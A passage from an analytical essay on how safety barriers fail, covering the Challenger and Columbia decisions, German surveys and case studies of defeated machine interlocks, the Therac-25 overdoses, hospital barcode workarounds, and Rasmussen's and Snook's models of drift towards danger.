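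Mulloy rejected the reasoning. NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and he objected to creating one on the eve of a launch, since a limit might mean waiting until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers returned to the call and recommended launching. When NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

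Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night its engineers tried instead to prove that the motor would fail, but they couldn't.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass the argument further up. The launch director, who never heard of it, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F. The Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. In the morning an inspection team measured about 8°F on part of the right booster, but no rule set a limit for surface temperatures, so the team did not report the reading. The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch. The Commission traced the accident to the destruction of the seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand motor.

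### Bad communication or a deliberate gamble?

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process. The people who could have stopped the launch did not know about the recent trouble with the joint, Thiokol's first written recommendation not to launch, or its engineers' continued opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything. It criticized Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the verdict more harshly, saying that managers at both organizations had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

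This made it easy to conclude that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared the repeated flights with eroded O-rings to Russian roulette.

Diane Vaughan, who coined "normalization of deviance", at first believed something similar. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls choosing Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial supposed violations against NASA's rules and found that the managers had followed the rules. Commission members had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but a waiver at NASA was a signed document that officials could issue only after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts, because a procedure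 written before the first flight required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

Vaughan also found that the Commission's witnesses gave a lopsided picture. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but investigators called only the seven who had opposed the launch. NASA did not always put the schedule first. It had already delayed Challenger three times and the flight before it seven times, and the booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had once caused a two-month delay.

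### Vaughan's explanation

*The Challenger Launch Decision*, the 1996 book based on this research, attributes the accident to conformity and mistake. Its explanation has three parts.

Normalization of deviance describes how engineers came to accept known damage. Each time inspectors found damage, engineers first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it, found a margin of safety and redefined it as an acceptable risk. A successful flight made that decision a precedent for the next one. Managers and engineers did this together, and the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had themselves prepared the charts that justified the earlier flights.

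Vaughan argues that NASA kept launching because of a culture of production. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget from the beginning, and NASA tried to secure its funding by flying more often and watching costs. Engineers' training and earlier jobs had taught them to expect tight budgets and to respect the hierarchy. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas eroded O-rings cost little.

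Structural secrecy explains why nobody stopped them. Everybody concerned knew about the erosion, but the organization's structure hid how serious it was. Arguments that took a day at the lowest level of the flight readiness review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. After the cold flight of January 1985, Marshall's managers reduced an 18-page briefing to one page and left out its mention of temperature. The damage was also hard to interpret at the time, because several clean flights after a bad one looked like proof that a repair had worked.

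Vaughan's finding that people mostly followed the rules is well supported, but she overstates it in places. She faults the Commission for reporting that Ray called the booster design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written that making no change to it was unacceptable. The Commission quotes that phrase correctly, and Ray's 1979 memo was much harsher. She also reads Boisjoly's word "catastrophe" as an official category that had lost its emotional force, which hardly fits a memo that also speaks of "very real fear". NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, but officials at that level did not know about the one for O-ring erosion. Marshall's definition also kept a constraint in force until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight, and by 1985 they expected erosion to recur.

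These objections weaken the claim about rules more than the theory as a whole, which requires only that most of those involved sincerely thought the joint was safe enough. According to Vaughan, her main interviewees at NASA and Thiokol accepted her conclusions, except for Boisjoly, who complained, "You make us sound like puppets."

### What the flight data showed

Another explanation is that everyone analysed the data badly. The engineers had more data than they used, although Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they did not have enough to persuade the managers. The night before the launch, participants compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with three of the 20 at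 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

The increase in leak-check pressure probably does not by itself explain the damage on the cold flights. All four cold flights came after the increase, but so did 11 warmer ones, and damage occurred on all four of the cold flights and only two of the warmer ones. Chance alone would produce that pattern about once in 90 times.

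The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which fits a curve relating the probability of an event to another quantity, here temperature. They estimated that a field joint had at least a 13 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut this to about 2 per cent. The first figure is uncertain because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of 31°F, but NASA did not need a precise figure to see that it could postpone the launch.

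A graph of all the flights might have won the argument for Thiokol's engineers, but it would not explain why they had to prove their case when the contractor normally had to show that the motor was ready. Here Vaughan's account and the statistical one complement each other. After years of accepting erosion, NASA's managers treated flying as the default and asked for numbers from anyone who wanted to stop.

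Challenger supports the idea that people defeat containment more strongly than Chernobyl does. The review process was itself a barrier, and one refusal that evening would probably have saved the crew. However, nobody switched off a safeguard, and there was no workaround in the usual sense, because the managers followed the review process. The joint was still badly designed, as its makers had known since 1977, so this case, too, fits the moderate version best.

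### Foam and the refused images

In a chapter of *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, Brown and La Porte, 2006), Vaughan compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA's specifications did not allow foam to come off the shuttle's external fuel tank, but the designers expected every flight to damage some of the thousands of heat-resistant tiles on the orbiter, the part that carried the crew, and they budgeted for replacing them. So when foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, NASA treated it as a maintenance matter. The O-rings had produced a trail of worried memos, but Vaughan found no such trail for the foam. A few days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about as large as the one that had hit the shuttle, said "We were comfortable with it" and expressed doubt that foam was the cause.

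Cameras had recorded the strike, and people across NASA watched the video during the 16-day mission. Engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers blocked the requests because these had not gone through the proper channels. Getting the images would also have meant turning the orbiter, lengthening the mission and probably delaying an important later one. The head of the mission management team, who was responsible for both schedule and safety, already regarded foam as harmless. Managers again asked worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, which was hard to do without the images.

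Engineers at Boeing, a major contractor, had estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. According to the historian of technology Brown, they did not know the model's limitations. The crew might have survived if not for the refusal, because investigators later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

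### Why the reforms after Challenger did not hold

After 1986, NASA reviewed all its critical parts, brought astronauts into management, let engineers take part in every level of the readiness review and moved control of the programme to headquarters. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board still found much the same problems as the Rogers Commission had. The board gave the organizational causes as much weight as the physical cause.

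The Commission had wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organization, which reported to the centre's director and got its money from the activities it was supposed to oversee. Other reforms gradually weakened. NASA's funding rose after Challenger and then fell, while the International Space Station imposed a new timetable. The agency's new head, Daniel Goldin, adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", and NASA cut safety staff again and left more of the work to contractors. Successful flights seemed to justify the cuts. Vaughan's chapter identifies the underlying mistake as the Commission's advice that NASA match its goals to its resources, because politicians set those resources.

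Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, so the Board's agreement with her is not independent evidence for her theory. Brown reads the accident reports differently. He thinks managers and engineers had been drifting apart since the 1960s, whereas Vaughan stresses how much they thought alike.

The Board recommended a flight schedule that fitted the available resources, better training for the mission management team and direct authority for the headquarters safety office. Its most ambitious proposal was an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would decide technical questions and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA was so eager to fly again that it began designing a new safety centre before reading the details, then learned that this was not what the Board wanted. Many people at NASA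 resisted the Board's version, which the agency was still setting up when Vaughan wrote her chapter. NASA later settled on technical authorities within the centres who could challenge programme managers.

NASA's attempt to change its culture was subject to the same schedule pressure it was meant to relieve. On 16 December 2003 the agency invited bids for a study of its culture, due by 6 January, and then extended the deadline by ten days. It wanted evidence of cultural change within six months.

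On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank again but missed the orbiter. NASA stopped flying for a year to deal with it. The shuttles then flew until 2011 without another loss.

Critics have since accused NASA of the same failing. In June 2024 it sent two astronauts to the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which engineers knew had a small helium leak. More leaks followed, and five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, and its head, Bill Nelson, referred to the two lost shuttles when he explained the decision. The capsule landed safely that September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as its most serious type of mishap, and Nelson's successor, Jared Isaacman, criticized the leadership and decision-making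 behind it.

NASA responded differently to a fault in Orion, its capsule for flights to the Moon. Charred material had broken away from the heat shield on an uncrewed flight in 2022. Engineers reproduced the fault in the laboratory, traced it to trapped gas and changed the re-entry path for the next flight, which would carry a crew and use the same kind of shield. Charles Camarda, who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, argued that NASA was repeating its old mistakes. The crew returned safely in April 2026. That does not prove Camarda wrong, since 24 shuttle flights had also returned safely before Challenger was lost, but NASA understood the heat shield much better than it had understood the O-rings.

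## How often do people disable safety interlocks, and why?

Factory machines are a better guide to how often people bypass safeguards on an ordinary day than Chernobyl or the two lost shuttles, which are famous because they ended in disaster. A typical machine tool has an interlock on its sliding door, but a worker who wants to see or reach the cutter can often make the interlock respond as if the door were shut. Specialists call this "defeating" the safeguard. Some of the best figures come from Germany, where the institutions that insure workers against accidents also inspect workplaces and have surveyed the practice twice.

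### Two German surveys

People who knew metalworking firms estimated that, on average, just under 37 per cent of protective devices were defeated, 14 per cent permanently and 23 per cent temporarily. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) collected these estimates in 940 questionnaires for *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, and three members of the team, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), reported the breakdown in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*. About 65 per cent of the questionnaires came from inspectors and company safety specialists, and the rest came from other people on training courses. The team asked for estimates because the insurers' inspectors kept reporting severe accidents on machines with defeated safeguards, but the accident statistics had no category for them.

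The questionnaire asked about protective devices, but people often misquote the figure as a share of machines. A press release from the time, still on the website of the insurers' umbrella body DGUV, says that at least 37 per cent of all stationary industrial machines were affected. The two shares can differ a lot. For example, if every machine has three guards and workers defeat one on each, a third of the guards are defeated but all of the machines are affected.

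The second survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), did ask about machines. It ran from 2020 to 2022 and received 839 answers.

| | 2006 report | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Inspectors, company safety specialists and course participants | Mostly safety professionals, reached through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
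| What they estimated | Share of protective devices defeated | Share of machines with defeated safeguards |
| Permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The later estimate is ten percentage points lower, but the two surveys can't settle whether defeating safeguards has become rarer. The later survey covered many industries in which the practice seems to be less common. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the 2006 sample, the estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. That could still hide an improvement, because a machine counts if even one of its guards is defeated, so a share of machines tends to be higher than a share of devices. Among the later respondents, 57.3 per cent believed that people defeated safeguards on fewer machines than ten years before, and 18.5 per cent believed the opposite.

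Nobody in either survey inspected a random sample of machines. Apfeld and colleagues considered a full count but judged it far too expensive, since there were about 133,000 firms in metalworking alone. They relied instead on opinions, which varied with who was asked. Company safety specialists, for example, put the share of defeated devices at just under a third. Respondents to the later survey chose to take part, and people who have seen a problem may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. But workers have good reason to hide a defeated interlock from the safety officer, which would push the estimates down. The figures show that the practice is common, but they are not precise enough to distinguish 27 per cent from 37.

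### What the managers knew

In the later survey, 50.7 per cent of respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in a company where they worked or which they supervised. Only 16.9 per cent clearly said no. DGUV treats such knowledge as tolerance, although a manager who finds out may stop the practice. Where a superior had known, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. For permanent defeats, the figures were 10.9 and 5.7 per cent. DGUV also gives corresponding accident rates of 36.8 and 17.9 per cent, apparently the shares of respondents who knew of at least one accident caused by a defeated safeguard.

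DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence. They probably do have some, but the correlation could arise in other ways. The more safeguards people defeat, the likelier it is that a manager will notice one. An accident leads to an investigation, which may reveal that the foreman knew all along. Company size may also play a part. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, respondents put the share of affected machines at 37.1 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent in large companies, and they also reported more often that a manager had known. (Some of DGUV's analysis of small firms needs care. It states that everyone who found defeating acceptable or sometimes tolerable came from one, but it puts that group at 18.6 per cent of respondents, and only 14 per cent of respondents came from small firms.)

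Even if managers' tolerance accounted for the whole difference, it would not explain many of the defeated safeguards. Respondents thought that nearly 23 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards in companies where managers did not tolerate the practice.

### Why workers do it

The 2006 team also studied 202 actual cases. When an inspector found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit, or someone at the firm pointed one out, the inspector filled in a long questionnaire, ideally with the machine's operator. This method favours tampering that is easy to see, but it is much closer to the facts than a general estimate.

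Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and in three quarters of cases workers didn't need to make or buy a special tool. Many interlock switches use an actuator, a shaped piece of metal on the door that slides into the switch when the door closes. Workers put a spare actuator into the switch and left the door open. Others bridged the switch electrically, as Chernobyl's operators could with jumper wires, or unscrewed it. Most of the machines were fairly recent, with 58 per cent dating from 1995 or later.

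The reasons people gave suggest production pressure, though less clearly than one might expect. In the general questionnaire, 43 per cent of the answers about motives concerned time or output, but only 14 per cent explicitly named pressure of time or performance. The rest named saving time (22 per cent) or higher production (7 per cent). A worker may want to save time because the foreman is demanding more parts or just to finish a tedious job, and convenience was the second most common single answer.

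In the later survey, 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance as tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52.1 per cent named setting up and 51.1 per cent named repair. For all of these tasks, the worker needs to watch the moving machine from close by, and the guard is in the way. About a quarter of the operators in the 202 cases said the benefit was faster work and higher output, and a similar share said they needed to see what the machine was doing. Just over 9 per cent said they could not do the work otherwise. Inspectors found that some 30 to 40 per cent of the machines on which people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or for setting up offered no safe way of doing the job with the safeguard in place.

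These operators were looking for a way round a barrier, as we would expect from the claim about human search, but in many cases the designer had left them no other way to do their work. In 19 of the 202 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the operator how to defeat the safeguard, and in ten cases the necessary code, key or connector had come with the machine. In the later survey, about 21 per cent of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards on site, mostly while installing or testing machines.

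People often left a bypass in place after finishing the task it was made for. Apfeld and colleagues report that in 69 per cent of cases nobody restored the safeguard for automatic running, although in 90 per cent it would have been quick to do. This also endangers people who had no part in the decision, and 5 per cent of the operators did not know that their machine had a defeated safeguard. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes a British case in which a machinist reached into a milling machine with a stick to clear metal shavings. The machinist's hand slipped and the cutter almost severed a finger. Someone had disabled the machine's door interlock at least two years earlier. SafeWork SA's *Dangers of bypassing safety devices* describes a machine in South Australia whose interlock someone had bypassed with a home-made metal key. The machine trapped a worker,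 who suffered broken ribs.

Inspectors and safety specialists thought the tampering was more dangerous than operators did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the hazard at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues assume that the experts were about right. The machines in the 202 cases had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, but the tampering was not always the cause, and nobody knows how many hours people had worked on these machines without harm. Respondents to the general questionnaire guessed that defeated safeguards caused about a quarter of accidents on machines. If they were right, about three quarters had other causes, which counts against the idea that containment fails mainly because people disable it.

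### "The norm" in British workshops

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned interviews about the defeating of interlocks on computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut metal by following a program. The resulting report, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, found that managers, supervisors and operatives all felt the practice was common. The study was small, and HSE warns that its findings may not hold for British engineering as a whole, but it is useful for its detailed account of what people told the interviewers.

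Jeremy Procter gives some of that detail in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*. (Procter runs a company that makes machine guards, so he has a commercial interest in better ones.) Operators complained that they couldn't see well through the guards, especially when trying out a new program, and that flying metal soon scratched the clear panels. Some workpieces were too large or awkward for the guard to close. Some operators wanted to smooth the edges of one part of a workpiece while the machine was still cutting another, purely to increase output. Most knew the hazards, but believed that experience protected them and that warning signs were for apprentices. A few suspected that the guards were really there to protect the designers, who wanted to claim they had met the standards.

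### The Therac-25

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left some hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation that went on sale in late 1982. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks to keep it within safe settings and independent circuits to monitor its electron beam, and its computer only made it more convenient to use. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that AECL gave the new model's software much more of the responsibility for safety and decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks. They saw this as part of a trend among companies that thought hardware interlocks not worth the expense or trusted software more.

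AECL installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died. A single programmer had written the software over several years, building on routines from an even older model. Different tasks in the program shared memory without proper coordination, so what the machine did could depend on which task accessed it first. Such errors, called race conditions, played an important part in the accidents.

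The Therac-20's software had errors like those in the Therac-25, but nobody had noticed them. *The Therac-25 Incidents* identifies one of them as the error that caused the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks caught the consequences, so no one was hurt and no one looked for the cause. This is close to a controlled comparison, which is rare for accidents, because both machines had the same error and only the Therac-20 had the interlocks.

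AECL was very confident in the design. Its safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. In November 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, Canadian radiation officials asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed, including one at a clinic in Yakima, Washington, which wrote to AECL about it in January 1986. AECL answered that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had known about the Hamilton overdose since July 1985.

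The operators had got used to a machine that kept stopping. *The Operator Interface*, a companion text to Leveson and Turner's article, explains that after a less serious fault the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times before a full reset was needed. The screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Most of these messages did not concern the patient's safety. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 malfunctions of one type alone on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

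Before AECL installed the first machine, operators also complained that typing in a treatment plan took too long, so AECL let them copy data by pressing the return key. This shortcut was involved in several of the accidents.

None of this was a workaround in the usual sense, because AECL had provided both the "P" key and the shortcut, and the operators used them as intended. The habit of pressing "P" can explain why a treatment might continue after the machine had stopped it, but not why the beam went wrong. The main gap in the containment was already there when the machines left the factory. The case could support the weak version of the claim, in which design matters most. However, AECL had decided to leave out barriers that the previous model had, and if cost was one of the reasons, production pressure had affected safety before any operator touched the machine. It is hard to say how much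 cost mattered, because there was never an official investigation, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, and so little is known about how AECL managed the software.

In 1987 AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Thirty years later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson wrote that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which brings back some of the dependence on software that the repair had removed.

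### Barcodes in hospitals

Hospital computers can record each time somebody overrides a safeguard, which gives firmer numbers than the German estimates. In many hospitals, nurses scan the barcodes on a drug's packaging and the patient's wristband before giving the drug, and the computer alerts them if the two don't match. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, watched and interviewed nurses and other staff at five American hospitals and analysed a month of computer records from four of them. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of the roughly 308,000 drug doses they recorded and for 4.2 per cent of the patient checks.

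The nurses had to give a reason for each override. For about 77 per cent of the drug overrides, they reported that the barcode would not scan, without saying why. Another 16 per cent involved torn, smudged or missing barcodes. Sometimes a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. Of the patient overrides, 60 per cent were due to missing or unreadable wristbands, and most of the rest to flat batteries and broken equipment. The nurses recorded only 47 of nearly 38,000 overrides as cases where the proper procedure was slower or harder than the alternative.

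The log may understate how often nurses cut corners, because they reported their own reasons and could easily enter "would not scan" when in a hurry. More importantly, it misses workarounds that the computer can't detect. Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorframes, clipboards, scanners and nurses' belts. A nurse who scans one of these creates a record of a correct check, even if the patient is in another room. Nurses also scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each one, and carried drugs for several patients on one tray.

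The study lists 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause. One cause, slow or difficult scanning procedures, contributed to 14 of the 15 workarounds. Some computer carts did not fit through the doors of patients' rooms, so nurses left the cart in the corridor and took the scanner in. If the computer then warned that the drug was meant for someone else, the nurse couldn't see the warning.

The system still caught many mistakes. In one year, nurses at the four hospitals apparently changed their actions in response to 23,828 alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans. A safeguard can be well worth having even if people bypass it one time in ten. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how many patients the workarounds harmed, so nobody can compare that number with the mistakes the alerts prevented.

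### Taking away the reason

One way to stop people from defeating an interlock is to make it harder. European rules have long required protective devices that people can't defeat by simple means, which a standard quoted by Apfeld and colleagues defined as by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, a piece of sheet metal, a key or a coin. Procter suggests switches that respond only to their own coded actuator. But these measures don't help a worker see the cutter, so someone who defeated the interlock for that reason may remove the whole guard instead.

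The other way is to remove the reason for defeating the safeguard. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes how, after the 2006 report, the German insurers developed a matrix for assessing the incentive to defeat a safeguard, along with an app and examples of good design. ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for machine guards, follows the same idea. The assessor lists every task people do at the machine, including rare and awkward ones such as clearing a jam, and the operating mode for each. The assessor then asks whether the worker can do each task with the safeguard working. If not, somebody will almost certainly defeat the safeguard. If so, the assessor checks whether the job would be faster or easier without the safeguard, whether the worker would see more, and whether production would continue. Every advantage is an incentive to defeat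 the safeguard, so the designer tries to remove it and then repeats the comparison.

A little arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose that stopping the machine, opening the guard and restarting takes four minutes for each jam. Defeating the interlock took 12 minutes on average in the German cases, so a worker would recover that time after three jams, probably within a morning. Now suppose the designer adds a mode in which the machine creeps forward with the guard open, but only while the worker holds down a button, and that this cuts the delay to half a minute. The worker would then need 24 jams to recover the 12 minutes, and so would have much less to gain from defeating the interlock.

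Incentives to bypass a safeguard vary with the task, so each task has to be assessed separately. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial in four companies of a spreadsheet that lists 72 possible incentives. Safety staff marked those that applied to each combination of task and safeguard, and the tool used their marks to estimate the probability of bypassing. Of 46 combinations, seven were rated high, 13 significant, 24 moderate and two low. On one small bag press, the same interlocked gate was rated high for troubleshooting the compressed-air system and moderate for normal operation. One of the two low ratings was for a guard that workers had no reason to open, because they only had to watch the machine from outside.

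That trial tested whether safety staff could use the tool and found its answers plausible, but not whether bypassing fell afterwards, for which there is little direct evidence. The German figures for different kinds of safeguard fit the theory. In the later survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors, but only 14.9 per cent said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. DGUV says this is because such devices get in the way less. They may also be harder to bypass with a bit of metal, in which case the figures would equally support making safeguards harder to defeat.

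Koppel and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after comparison. They report that changes to the barcode systems and to hospital policies reduced several workarounds, though they do not say by how much, and they conclude that following the policy should nearly always be easier than working around it. However, Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites a newer observational study that still found widespread problems with barcode scanning. Many companies have also yet to try the cheapest remedy, which is to consider these problems before buying a machine. Only 56.3 per cent of DGUV's respondents said that their companies did. A proper test would add the new operating mode to only some machines, then compare the number of open guards in each group during unannounced inspections.

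## Why does a deviation that does no harm lead to the next one?

Most defeated interlocks hurt nobody on a given day, and the damaged O-rings on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster hurt nobody either. People could go back to the rule after each harmless deviation, but they often deviate further. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave one of the best-known explanations of why this happens.

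### Pressure towards a boundary that nobody can see

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by asking for more output at lower cost, and workers move it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety edge.

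One deviation can lead to the next without anyone looking for a way past a safety barrier, because people normally vary how they work. No set of instructions settles every detail of a job, so people keep trying small changes. Rasmussen called this an "adaptive search" and compared it to the random movement of molecules in a gas. People soon notice which changes save effort, and managers let them know which ones save money.

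A slight bias in small changes is enough to move working practice to the boundary. Suppose practice changes by one small step a week, with 55 per cent of the steps going towards the boundary and 45 per cent away from it. Practice then moves a tenth of a step closer in an average week and uses up a margin of 20 steps in about 200 weeks, or nearly four years. Someone who watched for a month would probably see only people adjusting their work in both directions.

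The boundary is hard to see partly because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. Suppose the three independent barriers from the first section, each of which fails once in a hundred demands, are needed once a day. With all three in place, the plant can expect one accident in about 2,700 years. If someone removes one barrier, that falls to 27 years, and if someone in another department removes a second, it falls to 100 days. The first person could work there for a decade and probably see no effect. The second person's change would have been just as harmless in appearance if it had come first, but it makes the plant extremely dangerous. As Rasmussen put it, where the boundary lies for one person depends on which defences other people may have violated.

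One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His diagram of the causes includes a shipyard that had added heavy equipment, truck companies that routinely overloaded their vehicles, excess passengers, and managers who moved the ship to a port with a different berth and kept the crew short of time. These people worked in different organizations, and each was trying to save money or time in their own work. Rasmussen thought that if an extra safety measure had prevented the final mistake, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

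He also listed Chernobyl among the accidents that came from a slow migration under cost pressure. That description fits the designers, who shaped the shutdown system to suit the electricity grid, better than it fits the crew, who made their most dangerous changes in a single night.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt to a new margin by using it up. Safety campaigns help, but only while someone keeps running them. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Engineers made one such boundary visible after 1986, when they added a display of the reactivity margin to RBMK control rooms.

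### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied how separate groups can drift apart without noticing. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines an accident on 14 April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, although an American radar plane was there to control air traffic.

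The rules required fighters to search the no-fly zone with radar before any other aircraft entered it, but the helicopters often went in first because their work required it. Inside the zone, their crews also tended to stay on the radio frequency for aircraft on their way there, while the fighters used another. These habits had caused no disaster in about three years of flights. But that morning the fighter pilots believed they were the first to arrive, so they had no reason to expect friendly helicopters.

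Snook used the term "practical drift" to describe how units replace written rules with practices that suit their own work. The rules are meant for the rare day when every unit depends closely on the others. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so the rules seem cumbersome and each unit drops them. When the units suddenly do depend on one another, each acts as if the others were still following the written rules.

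These crews faced no competitor or sales target, so drift doesn't need commercial pressure. Local convenience can be enough, especially where nobody sees how the other units work. Production pressure therefore can't explain all drift, although Rasmussen's model allows for such cases because it also includes the wish for less effort.

### Savings now, costs later

A bypass saves time immediately, on every use, while the harm it does is rare and usually comes later. Suppose that defeating an interlock saves a worker four minutes, but one time in 10,000 it leads to an injury that results in 1,000 lost hours of work. That is an average loss of six minutes per use, so the bypass does more harm than good even if only time matters. But a worker who uses it five times a day, 220 days a year, will save more than 70 hours in the first year and has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing that year unhurt.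 After ten years, a third of such workers would still have had no injury, and they could truthfully say that in their experience the bypass was safe.

A firm with 20 of these workers should expect about two injuries a year, so it could detect a risk that hardly any of them could detect alone. If the accidents are rarer and larger, even the firm's records will show none. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, observe that many industries judge their safety by the absence of negative events, particularly minor ones, and that large fatal accidents sometimes surprise these industries.

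Precautions have the opposite problem, because their drawbacks are obvious and their benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Heimann (2005) called the result a "cycle of failure", which *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes. An organization begins cautiously and has few accidents. Its managers then worry about spending too much on precautions that seem unnecessary, and they relax their standards until something goes badly wrong.

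### What 24 safe flights could show

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had the same independent risk *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁴. At the 95 per cent level, a common statistical standard, the risk could be as high as the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 per cent. By that standard, the record was compatible with losing more than one shuttle in every nine flights.

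| Risk of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 78.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 61.6% |
| 1 in 25 | 37.5% |
| 11.7% | 5% |

Richard Feynman compared the first two risks in the table in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He asked what caused their "fantastic faith in the machinery".

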